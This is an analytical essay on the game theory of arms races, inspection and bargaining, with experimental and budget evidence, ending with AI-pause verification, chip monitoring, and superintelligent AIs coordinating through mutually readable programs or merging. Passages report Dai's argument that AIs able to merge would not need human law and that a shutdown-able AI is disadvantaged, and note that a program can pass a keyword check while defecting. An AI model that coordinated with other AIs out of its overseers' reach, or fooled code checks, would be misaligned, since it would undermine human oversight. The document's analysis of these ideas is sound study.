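Letting one side see the other's arms before choosing its own doesn't reduce arming. Suppose A buys first. If A buys only 10 units of arms, B's best reply is to buy about 35, and A ends up with 35 units of goods. If A buys 50, B also buys 50, and each ends up with 50 units of goods. A can't do better than that, so both sides buy as many arms as they would without the inspection.

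Making arms visible can still help prevent war by removing some of the private information that Fearon blamed for war. To prevent arming as well, inspection must do more, such as give one side time to respond before the other's new arms are ready.

### Secret arsenals

In the earlier deterrence example, where 70 percent of resources would survive a war, 6 units of arms each were enough to keep the peace. If neither side can see the other's arms, A can save its 6 units, and B won't attack because it still expects to face them. But B has the same reason to save. If both sides had no arms, either could buy a single unit, attack, and expect 239 units instead of the 200 that peace is worth. So when arms are hidden, neither 6 units each nor zero will keep the peace.

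Meirowitz and Sartori developed this reasoning in a model published in 2008. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) discusses an early draft of it. Two rivals start with no secrets. Each buys arms that the other can't see, then they bargain, and they fight if the bargaining fails. Each does best to keep the other guessing about how much it has bought. A well-armed side will ask for more, but its rival may suspect a bluff and refuse. This creates some risk of war, unless war is so damaging that neither side would ever start one. Unlike Fearon's rivals, who start with private information, these rivals create it by arming in secret.

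Secrecy can also lead to an attack on a state that has no new weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) models a state that can invest in arms that would shift the balance of power. If its rival is certain to see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may try to finish arming before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

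Visibility prevents arming in this model, but not in the running example, because here the rival can respond before the new arms are ready and its threat to do so is credible.

### Visible arms and unpredictable rivals

Even perfectly visible arms don't guarantee peace. In Jackson and Morelli's model, two countries choose their arms at the same time in each period. Each then sees the other's arms and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose arms again in the next period. In the basic version, they can't bargain.

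As in the earlier models, the countries can stay unarmed if war is destructive enough, and may fight at once if it does little enough damage. Between these extremes, Jackson and Morelli find that war eventually breaks out, at an unpredictable time, and that the countries vary their arms among three kinds of level. "Doves" have few arms and are sometimes attacked, "hawks" have many and attack doves, and "deterrents" have just enough to discourage a hawk from attacking.

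A small version with the running example's rivals shows how these levels depend on each other. Suppose A and B can each buy 2, 4 or 8 units of arms per period. The winner of a war would take the two thirds of all resources that survive it, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. Each period counts half as much as the one before.

| Level | Arms | How often each side chooses it | What happens |
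|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2 | 37.5% | Hawks attack it |
| Deterrent | 4 | 59.6% | Nobody attacks it, and it attacks nobody |
| Hawk | 8 | 2.9% | It attacks doves |

If both sides always bought 4 units, either could drop to 2 without provoking an attack. If both always bought 2, either could gain by buying 8 and attacking. The two sides therefore keep varying their arms. In about 2 percent of periods, a hawk with 8 units meets a dove with 2 and attacks, so the chance of war within 32 periods is about even.

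Jackson and Morelli contrast this result with Powell's model, where countries take turns to arm. Each country in Powell's model chooses its arms knowing that its rival can respond before it can adjust them, and peace lasts. In Jackson and Morelli's model, rivals can see all of each other's arms, but only after both have chosen them.

They also consider what happens if the two sides can sometimes settle, with the dove paying the hawk not to attack. If a binding settlement is possible 80 percent of the time, being a dove is less dangerous, so hawks have to become more common before the deterrent level is worth its cost. Their frequency triples to about 9 percent. The chance of war falls from 2.2 to 1.3 percent per period, but the two sides confront each other three times as often and spend slightly more on arms. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *Dispute Resolution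 Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that institutions that settle disputes, by making war less likely, may encourage states to arm and to enter disputes.

Jackson and Morelli find some support for the explanation in records from 1816 to 2000. Disputes per country became more common, wars per country became somewhat rarer, and the relative size of countries' armies varied more. But the trends are noisy, and negotiated settlements became less common, which doesn't fit the explanation very well.

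### When inspection makes a side less safe

States could show that they aren't arming by letting inspectors in, but few make such deals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections also reveal information that would help an attacker. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how well the base is defended. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack using what it has learned.

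In this model, A can attack or offer B a share of the disputed goods. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to build new arms. A then gets a signal that may reveal any attempt to arm. The process repeats until one side starts a conflict or B succeeds in arming, after which the two only bargain. A deal lasts only if neither side would gain by breaking it.

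The two requirements can conflict. In a simplified case, A and B have 200 units of goods to divide and equal forces that cost nothing to keep. A war would leave 160 units for the winner, so each side expects 80 from fighting. B could also build a cheap new weapon in secret. If B succeeds, it can claim 150 units. If A notices in time, it attacks before the weapon is ready.

| How A monitors B | Chance of catching B | A's chance of winning a war | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
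|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 20% | 50% | 80 | 136 | 216 |
| Inspectors who learn little else | 80% | 55% | 88 | 88 | 176 |
| Inspectors who also learn B's defences | 80% | 80% | 128 | 80 | 208 |

A deal is possible only if the total is no more than 200. In the first row, B has an 80 percent chance of getting 150 units by cheating and a 20 percent chance of an even fight, so cheating is worth 136 to B. A would do better to attack than to offer that much. In the second row, cheating is worth only 88 to B, and both sides would accept an even split.

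In the third row, inspectors are as likely to catch B as in the second, but their presence makes an attack much more attractive to A. A will accept no less than 128 units, which leaves at most 72 for B. B can get 80 by shutting the inspectors out and fighting on even terms, so it refuses. Without a deal, A expects B to build the weapon and attacks first. The war destroys 40 units that both sides wanted to save.

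Coe and Vaynman find that some deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn whether B was cheating and nothing else, however tempting the new weapon and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, B would be no better off cheating than if there had never been a deal, and keeping the deal saves the cost of arming and of responding to it.

Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence of a secret weapons programme. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman point out that, without a deal, B refuses inspection even though everyone knows it will arm. It refuses because letting A inspect would weaken it in a conflict.

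The severity of the conflict depends on what needs checking and where. Countries can count each other's warships from a distance, but cyber weapons are small and look like civilian software. Factories that make material for nuclear bombs are large and few, but a country could turn that material into bombs at any of dozens of military bases. Inspection is also more dangerous for a secretive government, which has more to lose from a stray observation.

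Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. American officials had learned about much of Iraq's earlier concealment only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, so inspections that found nothing did not reassure them. Coe had earlier explained the 2003 war by the cost of containing Iraq, and this account adds a reason the two sides couldn't agree on a cheaper arrangement.

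Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker. The powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count. Most of the Cold War agreements that Coe and Vaynman examine also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the settings matter, but not how much of the spending the dilemma caused. Other writers put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to reassure the hawks.

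### Strength that changes after the deal

An inspector can at best report what a rival has today. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be, for example because allies may or may not join them. Neither side hides anything. Once both learn the rebels' true strength, they can't renegotiate the division, but either side can reject it and fight.

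Suppose two rivals, equally strong on average, are dividing 100 units, of which 70 would survive a war. If each side's chance of winning could end up anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, neither would expect more than 42 units from fighting, so an even split guarantees peace. If the range is 25 to 75 percent, either side might come to expect 52.5 units. No division of 100 units gives both sides that much, so peace is no longer certain. In this example, peace is guaranteed only if the range is no wider than about 29 to 71 percent.

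The government may also risk a war it could have ruled out. Suppose it has an 88 percent chance of winning before any change, and 90 percent of resources would survive a war. If the rebels' chance of winning can vary between 9 and 15 percent, the government offers them about 14 units, which they will accept whatever their chance turns out to be. If the range widens to between 8 and 18 percent, the government would have to offer more than 16 units to be sure of peace. It does better to offer about 14 again and accept a 17 percent risk of war.

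Taylor takes both sides' arms as fixed, so the model doesn't show how uncertainty affects arming. It does suggest that a weaker side may not welcome inspectors, because a government that is a little unsure of that side's strength offers more to be safe.

### Checking a pause in AI development

Some proposals for avoiding a race to superintelligence would have the leading countries pause the development of more capable AI and check each other's compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such an agreement could last. It considers a leader and a follower six months behind, who both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development.

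If the follower broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader would have 12 months to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a programme that starts later moves faster. Two years into the pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months, although the visible gap between the two hasn't changed.

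Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time. If the rival notices in time, the race resumes. A country therefore gains nothing from a secret advance if the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent. As the time available to catch a secret advance shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 percent requires more intensive monitoring, which both countries must pay for.

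| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Both countries prefer the race once the last figure falls below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme cuts the limit to 10.9 months.

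An agreement would be harder for rivals as evenly matched as A and B. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If the two were also equally capable, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. An agreement could then work only if a short lead were not decisive.

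These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The calculation also counts a secret advance as successful once the follower passes the paused leader, although in the main scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The threat to resume the race must also be believable. In the scenario on which Gan bases the technical side of the model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer doing nothing to racing. At that risk, an agreement could hold only between about months 6 and 10, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

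Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how countries might verify compliance with limits on AI computing power. Each advanced chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chip had been used. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If it examined one device in a thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices.

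Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and effort, not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. A processor that reported only whether a chip had broken a rule could reduce that risk. But a country may suspect that its rival has built a hidden weakness into the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly, or putting every chip under two processors, one from each side.

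### Arms, plans and decision procedures

An inspector might see the arms a rival has or is building, what it plans to do, or the decision procedure that determines what it would do in any situation, including ones that never arise.

| What the inspector sees | Models that bear on it | What seeing it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Meirowitz and Sartori, Debs and Monteiro, Coe and Vaynman, Gan | Prevent wars over mistaken odds, and prevent arming if the other side can respond in time and would do so |
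| Plans | Jackson and Morelli, whose rivals see arms but can't predict the next choice | Prevent surprises |
| Decision procedure | None of the models in this section | Show how a rival would respond to arms |

Rivals may arm even when they know each other's plans. In the running example, A and B each buy 50 units because each correctly expects the other to buy 50. If A learned that B planned to buy none, A would still want to arm.

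Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. Promises and penalties that matter today may count for little once a country has overwhelming power, and intentions may change, either because new people take charge or because power changes the people who have it. Even knowing exactly what American leaders want now might therefore not reassure a rival.

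A could learn more by inspecting B's decision procedure than by inspecting its plan. Suppose A could verify that B would stay unarmed as long as A did, and that if A bought arms, B would match them before A could use them. A would then have no reason to arm, provided B couldn't switch to another procedure after the inspection. AI systems might be able to check this by inspecting each other's code.

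## What experiments and military budgets show

The models assume that each rival works out its best choice and expects the other to do the same. Economists have tested several of their predictions by paying students to play simplified versions of the games, often described without mentioning weapons or war.

### How much people arm

In the simplest test, the rivals cannot make a deal. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had pairs of students compete for a prize of 60 points. Each student chose how many points to spend, and the chance of winning equalled the student's share of the pair's spending. The fixed-prize model with *m* = 1 predicts that each student will spend 15 points, leaving the pair 30 points ahead. The students spent 29.3 on average, which left the average pair only 1.4 points ahead.

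Such overspending is common. Kimbrough and Sheremeta report that subjects in earlier contests spent 50 to 200 percent more than predicted, and that practice reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. Proposed reasons are that people make mistakes, misjudge their odds and enjoy winning. In two of Sheremeta's earlier experiments, people spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Rivals who calculated perfectly and didn't enjoy winning would presumably avoid the excess, but they would still spend the predicted 15 points each, which is half the prize.

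Groups may overspend on conflict more than individuals do. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* tested a model in which a group's size doesn't affect its spending. In the laboratory, groups spent substantially more than individuals, and by the end their losses were 257 percent of the predicted level. When members could see each other's contributions and punish one another for them, losses reached 869 percent of that level. Models that treat a state as a single decision-maker may therefore underestimate how much it will arm.

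People don't always arm too much, though. In Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003), groups of ten students played 30 rounds, and in each round every student chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them. With the experiment's payoffs, theory predicts seven predators, and three producers who spend 70 percent of their time on defence.

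Three groups played this version. Over the last ten rounds, producers in two of them averaged 69 percent. In the third they averaged 29 percent, which attracted more predators, and in two rounds everyone chose to be a predator, so nothing was produced. Most students chose sensibly given what they expected the others to do, so the difficulty was forming the right expectations.

In three more groups, an eleventh student set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as they did, but couldn't forbid anyone to become a predator. The predicted level was 80 percent of producers' time, just enough to make predation unprofitable. Over the last ten rounds, the average was 79 percent, with fewer than one predator per round.

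This armed peace is expensive. Each producer should earn $1.20 a round, compared with 41 cents under anarchy and $6 if nobody needed defence. All three students in charge tried cutting defence to 70 percent, hoping the others would keep producing. But at that level a lone predator makes about $2.26 and a producer at most $1.80, so the cut created an incentive for predation.

### Decisive arms and unequal rivals

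Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the effect of decisiveness and the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. In a design close to the running example, each member of a pair divided an endowment between producing and taking. The pair's production determined their total income, and their efforts at taking determined each member's share. According to Duffy and Kim's summary, subjects produced less when the rules made taking more effective, as the theory predicts.

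The gap between richer and poorer subjects also narrowed under some of the rules. Durham and colleagues add in *The Paradox of Power* (2008) that the richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough.

The running example has the same turning point. When A has 140 units of resources and B has 60, the two end up equal if *m* is 1. If *m* is 2, B would like more than 60 units of arms but has the resources for only 60, and A gets 55 percent of the goods. If *m* is 4, A gets 71 percent, slightly more than its 70 percent share of the resources. The paradox of power should therefore not reassure a poorer rival if a small lead in arms is likely to decide a war.

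Duffy and Kim also describe a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton, in which one player chose how much to defend and another then chose how much to take. Making attacks more effective led to more of them, again as predicted.

### What a chance to settle changes

Kimbrough and Sheremeta added a stage, before any spending, in which one student in each pair could offer the other a payment to avoid the contest. In the binding version, a student who accepted gave up any claim to the prize. In the non-binding version, the student could take the money and compete anyway. Across all versions, 104 students each played 30 rounds against changing opponents.

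| Version | Pairs that avoided a contest | Average spending by each side in a contest | Predicted gain per pair | Actual gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0% | 29.3 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Non-binding payments | 14% | 24.0 | 30 | 18.7 |
| Binding payments | 68% | 26.5 | 60 | 42.8 |

In theory, students should always accept a binding offer of 15 points, because that is what they can expect to earn from the contest. The average offer was 26, yet students rejected almost a third of offers. The offers they rejected averaged 23 points, although competing earned them only about 3.5. Some probably wanted to win, and students who made low offers also tended to reject more offers. Others may have resented an unequal split, as people often do in experiments where one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse.

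Non-binding payments produced about two fifths of the improvement that binding ones did, even though they should have had no effect, since the recipient has every reason to take the money and compete. Most of that improvement came from lower spending in the contests that still took place. When a student accepted an offer and competed anyway, the two sides spent about 25 and 23 points, compared with 27 and 29 after a rejection. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that an offer may signal a willingness to cooperate.

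These students made their deals before they spent anything, so the binding version resembles a disarmament treaty with a court to enforce it. In the two-stage game, rivals arm first and negotiate afterwards. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) reports an experiment much closer to that game. Subjects chose between production and protection, then bargained, and the winner took everything if the talks failed. Many compromised even when conflict would have earned them more. Although subjects were more peaceful than the theory predicts, most still put more into preparing for disagreement than it predicts.

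### Arming out of fear

In all of these games, players can use arms to win something. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, removed that motive to see whether people would still arm. They paired 228 students for 12 rounds. In each round, a player earned a few Australian dollars from a lottery, could buy one "rocket" for AU$1, and could pay AU$1.50 to attack.

If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all its past earnings and 90 percent of its future ones. If they had the same number, an attack ruined both. The attacker never won any money, so players who cared only about their earnings, and knew this about each other, should have bought no rockets and never attacked.

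| Version | Pairs | Average spent on rockets by each player (AU$, at most 12) | Pairs in which someone attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 29 | 7.22 | 45% |
| Rockets hidden | 29 | 7.60 | 10% |
| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 2.43 | 70% |
| The same, with a chance to trade | 26 | 3.27 | 27% |

Of the players who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 percent said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. Buyers had some reason to fear an attack. When rockets were visible, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and an attack followed in 13 of them, usually at once.

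Hiding the rockets made attacks much rarer but didn't reduce arming. A player who can't see the other side's rockets risks ruin by attacking. Secrecy tends to cause wars in the inspection models, but there an attacker can win a prize worth the risk. Seeing each other's arms didn't help players save. Among the pairs that stayed peaceful, players spent AU$10.38 each when rockets were visible and AU$7.96 when they were hidden.

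Low spending in the third version did not mean the players were safer, because many used their small head start to attack immediately, which ended the race. Most pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to close in a single round.

The trading version also gives some evidence on division rules. In each round, the two players could bargain over AU$7, and both lost the chance of further trade if either attacked. They nearly always agreed, and in 89 percent of cases they split the money equally. Demands rose by only about 3 cents with each extra rocket. This looks like the kind of norm Anbarci and colleagues hoped for, in which arms have little influence on the deal. But the players had little reason to give in to a threat, because an attacker would have lost money and all future trade by carrying it out.

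Abbink and colleagues think that leaders with excellent advisers might stay unarmed in this game. But they cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's warning that rational players can act very differently if there is even a slight doubt that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Superintelligent rivals might remove such doubts by inspecting each other's decision procedures, but the experiment suggests that just counting each other's weapons would not be enough.

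### A longer future

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction that rivals fight more readily when the future matters more. In each match, two students competed for a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid 30 points for arms. They could split the prize equally in every round, or either could force a fight in the first round. A fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize. The winner took the rest and the whole prize in every later round, with no further spending on arms, while the loser got no share of the prize in any round.

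The experimenters set the chance that the match would continue for another round at one of three values, and each of the 72 students faced all three. Theory predicts that students will settle if this chance is below one third and fight if it is above.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
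| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future clearly led to more fighting. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó with the same three chances of play continuing, a longer future led to more cooperation, but the subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player can eliminate the other.

Not every student behaved as predicted. More than a quarter of choices were to fight even when winning brought no future advantage, and some students kept settling when fighting paid better, perhaps because they disliked risk. Understanding the game was the best predictor of a student's behaviour. Two thirds of the 52 students who could explain why a longer future favours fighting behaved as predicted, compared with only four of the other 20. This suggests that, in a game with these payoffs, players who reason better are less likely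 to settle.

The experiment tested the choice between war and armed peace, but not the level of arming, because every student had to pay the same 30 points. The damage from a fight was also fixed. *The Costs of Conflict* (2014) kept the damage fixed in some treatments and made it depend on how heavily the two sides had armed in others. The reasoning is that rivals may be less eager to fight if arms make a conflict more destructive. Arms could then help keep the peace, but the rivals would still have to pay for them.

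Commitment problems cause fights even without arming. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) studied bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger and can't promise not to exploit its strength. War became more likely as the chance of continued dealings rose. In another experiment on shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found fewer preventive wars when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced these wars, and high fighting costs almost eliminated them if the rising side made a generous first offer. The commitment result is perhaps the most encouraging for rivals who can bind themselves, although it concerns promises about future shares, not arms.

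### What military budgets measure

Economists can change one factor at a time in a laboratory, but Abbink notes in a survey of conflict experiments that the artificial setting may make the results less informative about the outside world. A student who loses a contest loses only a few dollars. States have far more at stake, but many factors affecting them change at once.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used figures on military spending. The world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, which was 2.5 percent of its output, 6.9 percent of government spending and $352 per person (SIPRI 2026). Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, to the highest total the institute has recorded. The United States spent $954 billion, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion, together 51 percent of the total.

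These figures are only a rough measure of what armed peace costs, because they include spending on actual wars. Russia spent 7.5 percent of its output on its military in 2025, while it was fighting in Ukraine. Abbink and colleagues give American defence spending in 1967 as 9.1 percent of output and treat it as the height of the Cold War burden, but the United States was also fighting in Vietnam that year. The figures also include spending on tasks that have little to do with foreign rivals, such as disaster relief and controlling the population at home.

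Other errors make the figures too low. A budget may leave out secret programmes, and it doesn't include what conscripts could have earned in civilian jobs or the trade and investment that rivals forgo because they don't trust each other. Comparing countries is also difficult because a dollar pays for more soldiers in China than in the United States.

Even a perfect figure for military spending would be hard to compare with the models. A and B put half of their resources into arms, 20 times the world's 2.5 percent. The same formula gives 2.5 percent only if *m* is about 0.026, whereas the estimate from the battle data was around 0.5. At 0.026, a side with twice as many arms as its rival would win only 50.4 percent of the time. The running example greatly overstates what states spend, probably because it assumes that everything the rivals make is open to dispute.

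Two of the other models can produce a figure like 2.5 percent. In the deterrence example, where each side keeps its own goods in peacetime, A and B needed 1.1 units of arms out of 100 if 60 percent of resources would survive a war, and 6 units if 70 percent would. In the fixed-prize model with *m* = 1, two rivals together spend half of what they are disputing, so spending 2.5 percent of output would fit a dispute over 5 percent of output. With *m* = 0.5, the same spending would fit a dispute over 10 percent. We can't tell from the total whether states are holding back from a much larger arms race or have little to gain from one.

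Comparing spending over time is slightly more informative. McBride and Skaperdas cite average military spending of about 2.5 percent of output for 2007, almost the same share as in 2025, although the world economy grew considerably in between. This roughly fits models in which the share spent on arms doesn't depend on how rich the rivals are. But two similar figures 18 years apart are weak evidence, and Europe's military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025.

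In the models, two rivals can spend heavily on arms because of each other even when neither responds to the other's latest increase. If B went from 50 to 54 units of arms in the running example, A's best reply would still be almost exactly 50. Checking whether two rivals' budgets rise together is therefore not enough to tell whether they are in an arms race. China's military spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025 while that of the United States fell by 7.5 percent, but this doesn't rule out a race between them.

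## How conditional commitments could remove arming between superintelligent rivals

In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment, students who could make binding payments avoided most contests, but the experimenters enforced those deals. A and B have no one to enforce theirs. Some writers on AI expect superintelligent rivals to make binding deals without an enforcer, either by reading the code behind each other's promises or by building a common successor.

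### Why two AIs might merge instead of trading

An early version of the idea appears in Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each lacks information the other has. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside a company pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

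Two AIs could also avoid the agency costs by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then handing it everything they know and own. Each would need to verify only the new AI, and only while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

Minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common set of goals, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. A and B are in that position from the start.

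The message doesn't mention arms or explain how the AIs would set the weights. It also treats an AI as something that maximizes a definite goal. Dai had argued against that view of intelligence before, and suggested that it might fit an AI only after the AI had dealt with other kinds of goals, such as answering philosophical questions.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers what such mergers would mean for humans. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so preserving our laws for them to use would probably be futile. Dai also worries that an AI that humans can shut down or change could not merge with one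 they can't, so making an AI safer in this way might put it at a disadvantage. Both conclusions depend on AIs being able to coordinate easily, which Dai calls likely but doesn't try to prove.

### Does a price for strength lead to arming?

An exchange about arms under the LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (June 2017) begins with a sceptic's claim that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, because each could fake its source code and neither could trust the other.

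An optimist answers, much as Alexander does, that sufficiently rational agents would agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in that proportion. If they couldn't agree on a forecast, they could fight a war in 1 percent of the universe, or simulate one, and bind themselves to accept the result. Better still, they could merge by bargaining over the design of a joint AI, building it where both could watch, gradually transferring their resources to it, and shutting themselves down. The optimist expects this even if one AI is friendly to humans and the other wants only paperclips, since both would want to avoid the waste of an arms race.

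The sceptic thinks AIs might arm anyway, to discourage an attack. For example, an AI that suspected its rival of being a paperclip maximizer might spend resources protecting its power supply and make sure the rival noticed.

The sceptic's stronger argument is that the terms of the merger would start an arms race. The optimist has said that if turning off the paperclip AI would destroy some quantity of resources, it is better to merge and use half of that quantity for paperclips. But if the other AI would turn it off whenever the loss was small enough, the paperclip AI has a reason to make the loss larger by building defences and weapons.

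The optimist replies that the paperclip AI "doesn't need to invest anything", because both AIs can predict the arms race, the war and how much each side would lose, and bargain accordingly. For example, if the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other AI valued, the merged AI would simply give paperclips more weight. The sceptic points out that the two would then have to meet before the race started, and might exaggerate their strength. The optimist accepts that bargaining between AIs is very hard, but still expects them to find a way to get what both want.

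Who is right depends on what kind of strength raises a side's share. Suppose first that A and B set their terms by the arms each holds when talks open. This is the two-stage game again, so the sceptic is right and each side buys 50 units of arms beforehand.

Now suppose the rivals base their settlement on what each would have after the arms race that would follow if talks failed. That race would leave each with 50 units of goods. Skipping it saves 100 units, and if they split the saving equally, each ends up with 100. If A has already built 20 units of arms, the race would still leave each with 50 units of goods, so A's fallback is no better. But only 180 units of goods are left to share, so A ends up with 90, 10 fewer than if it had not armed early.

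So a deal can take military strength into account without giving either side a reason to build arms, provided the other side still has time to respond if the talks fail. The optimist's button is a bad illustration of this, because the paperclip AI gets more weight for already having the button, which it may have built to get that weight.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

A and B still need a way to make the deal binding. A simple promise from A to stay unarmed won't work, because B would still be tempted to arm. Similarly, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment will produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

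A and B can use a conditional commitment. Suppose each hands control of its arming to a program, and each program can read the other before either side buys arms. Both programs contain the same instruction, which is to stay unarmed and share the goods equally if the other program also contains it, and to build 50 units of arms if it doesn't. The table shows what happens when B uses this program and A uses either the same program or something else.

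| A's program | Arms bought by A | Arms bought by B | Goods A gets | Goods B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matching promise | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always build 50 units | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always build 1 unit | 1 | 50 | 3 | 146 |
| Always stay unarmed | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

A can get at most 50 units without making the matching promise, because its best reply to B's 50 units of arms is to build 50 of its own. A single unit of arms, which would have won A nearly everything from an unarmed rival, is now almost worthless.

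Rivals who relied on the threat of a future arms race had to place a weight of at least two thirds on the future. Here that weight can be zero, because B's program responds before A can use its arms. B would also want to carry out the threat, at least against a rival with 50 units, since B's best reply to 50 units is to build 50 itself.

A also risks nothing by using the conditional program instead of one that always builds 50 units. The two programs act differently only when B has made the matching promise, and in that case A gets 100 units instead of 50.

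#### Programs that read each other

Game theorists call a pair of programs like this a program equilibrium, because neither side can gain by submitting a different program. The name comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), though others had described the idea earlier. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

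*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), gives a simple example. Two players each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other player $3. Selfish players both take the dollar, although both would be better off if both gave. Each player could instead submit a program to choose on its behalf. Tennenholtz's program gives the $3 if the other program is an exact copy of itself and takes the $1 otherwise. If one player submits this program, the other does best by submitting it too, and each then gets $3.

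Exact copying is a fragile basis for peace between rivals who write their programs separately because, as Oesterheld points out, an extra space in one program would make both defect. Looser tests for cooperation can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As far as he remembers, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

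Later researchers have tried to make programs respond to what a rival does instead of how its code is written. A program can search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or it can run the other program to see what it does. Two programs that ran each other would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability without running the other.

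In the running example, A's program could stay unarmed 1 percent of the time without checking what B's program does. The rest of the time, it would simulate how B's program responds to it, stay unarmed if B does, and build 50 units if B doesn't. If B's program works the same way, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, with both sides unarmed. If B's program always builds 50 units, B gets about 51 units of goods, far less than the 100 it could have had. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and consider simulation relatively robust, because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

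#### Avoiding circular promises

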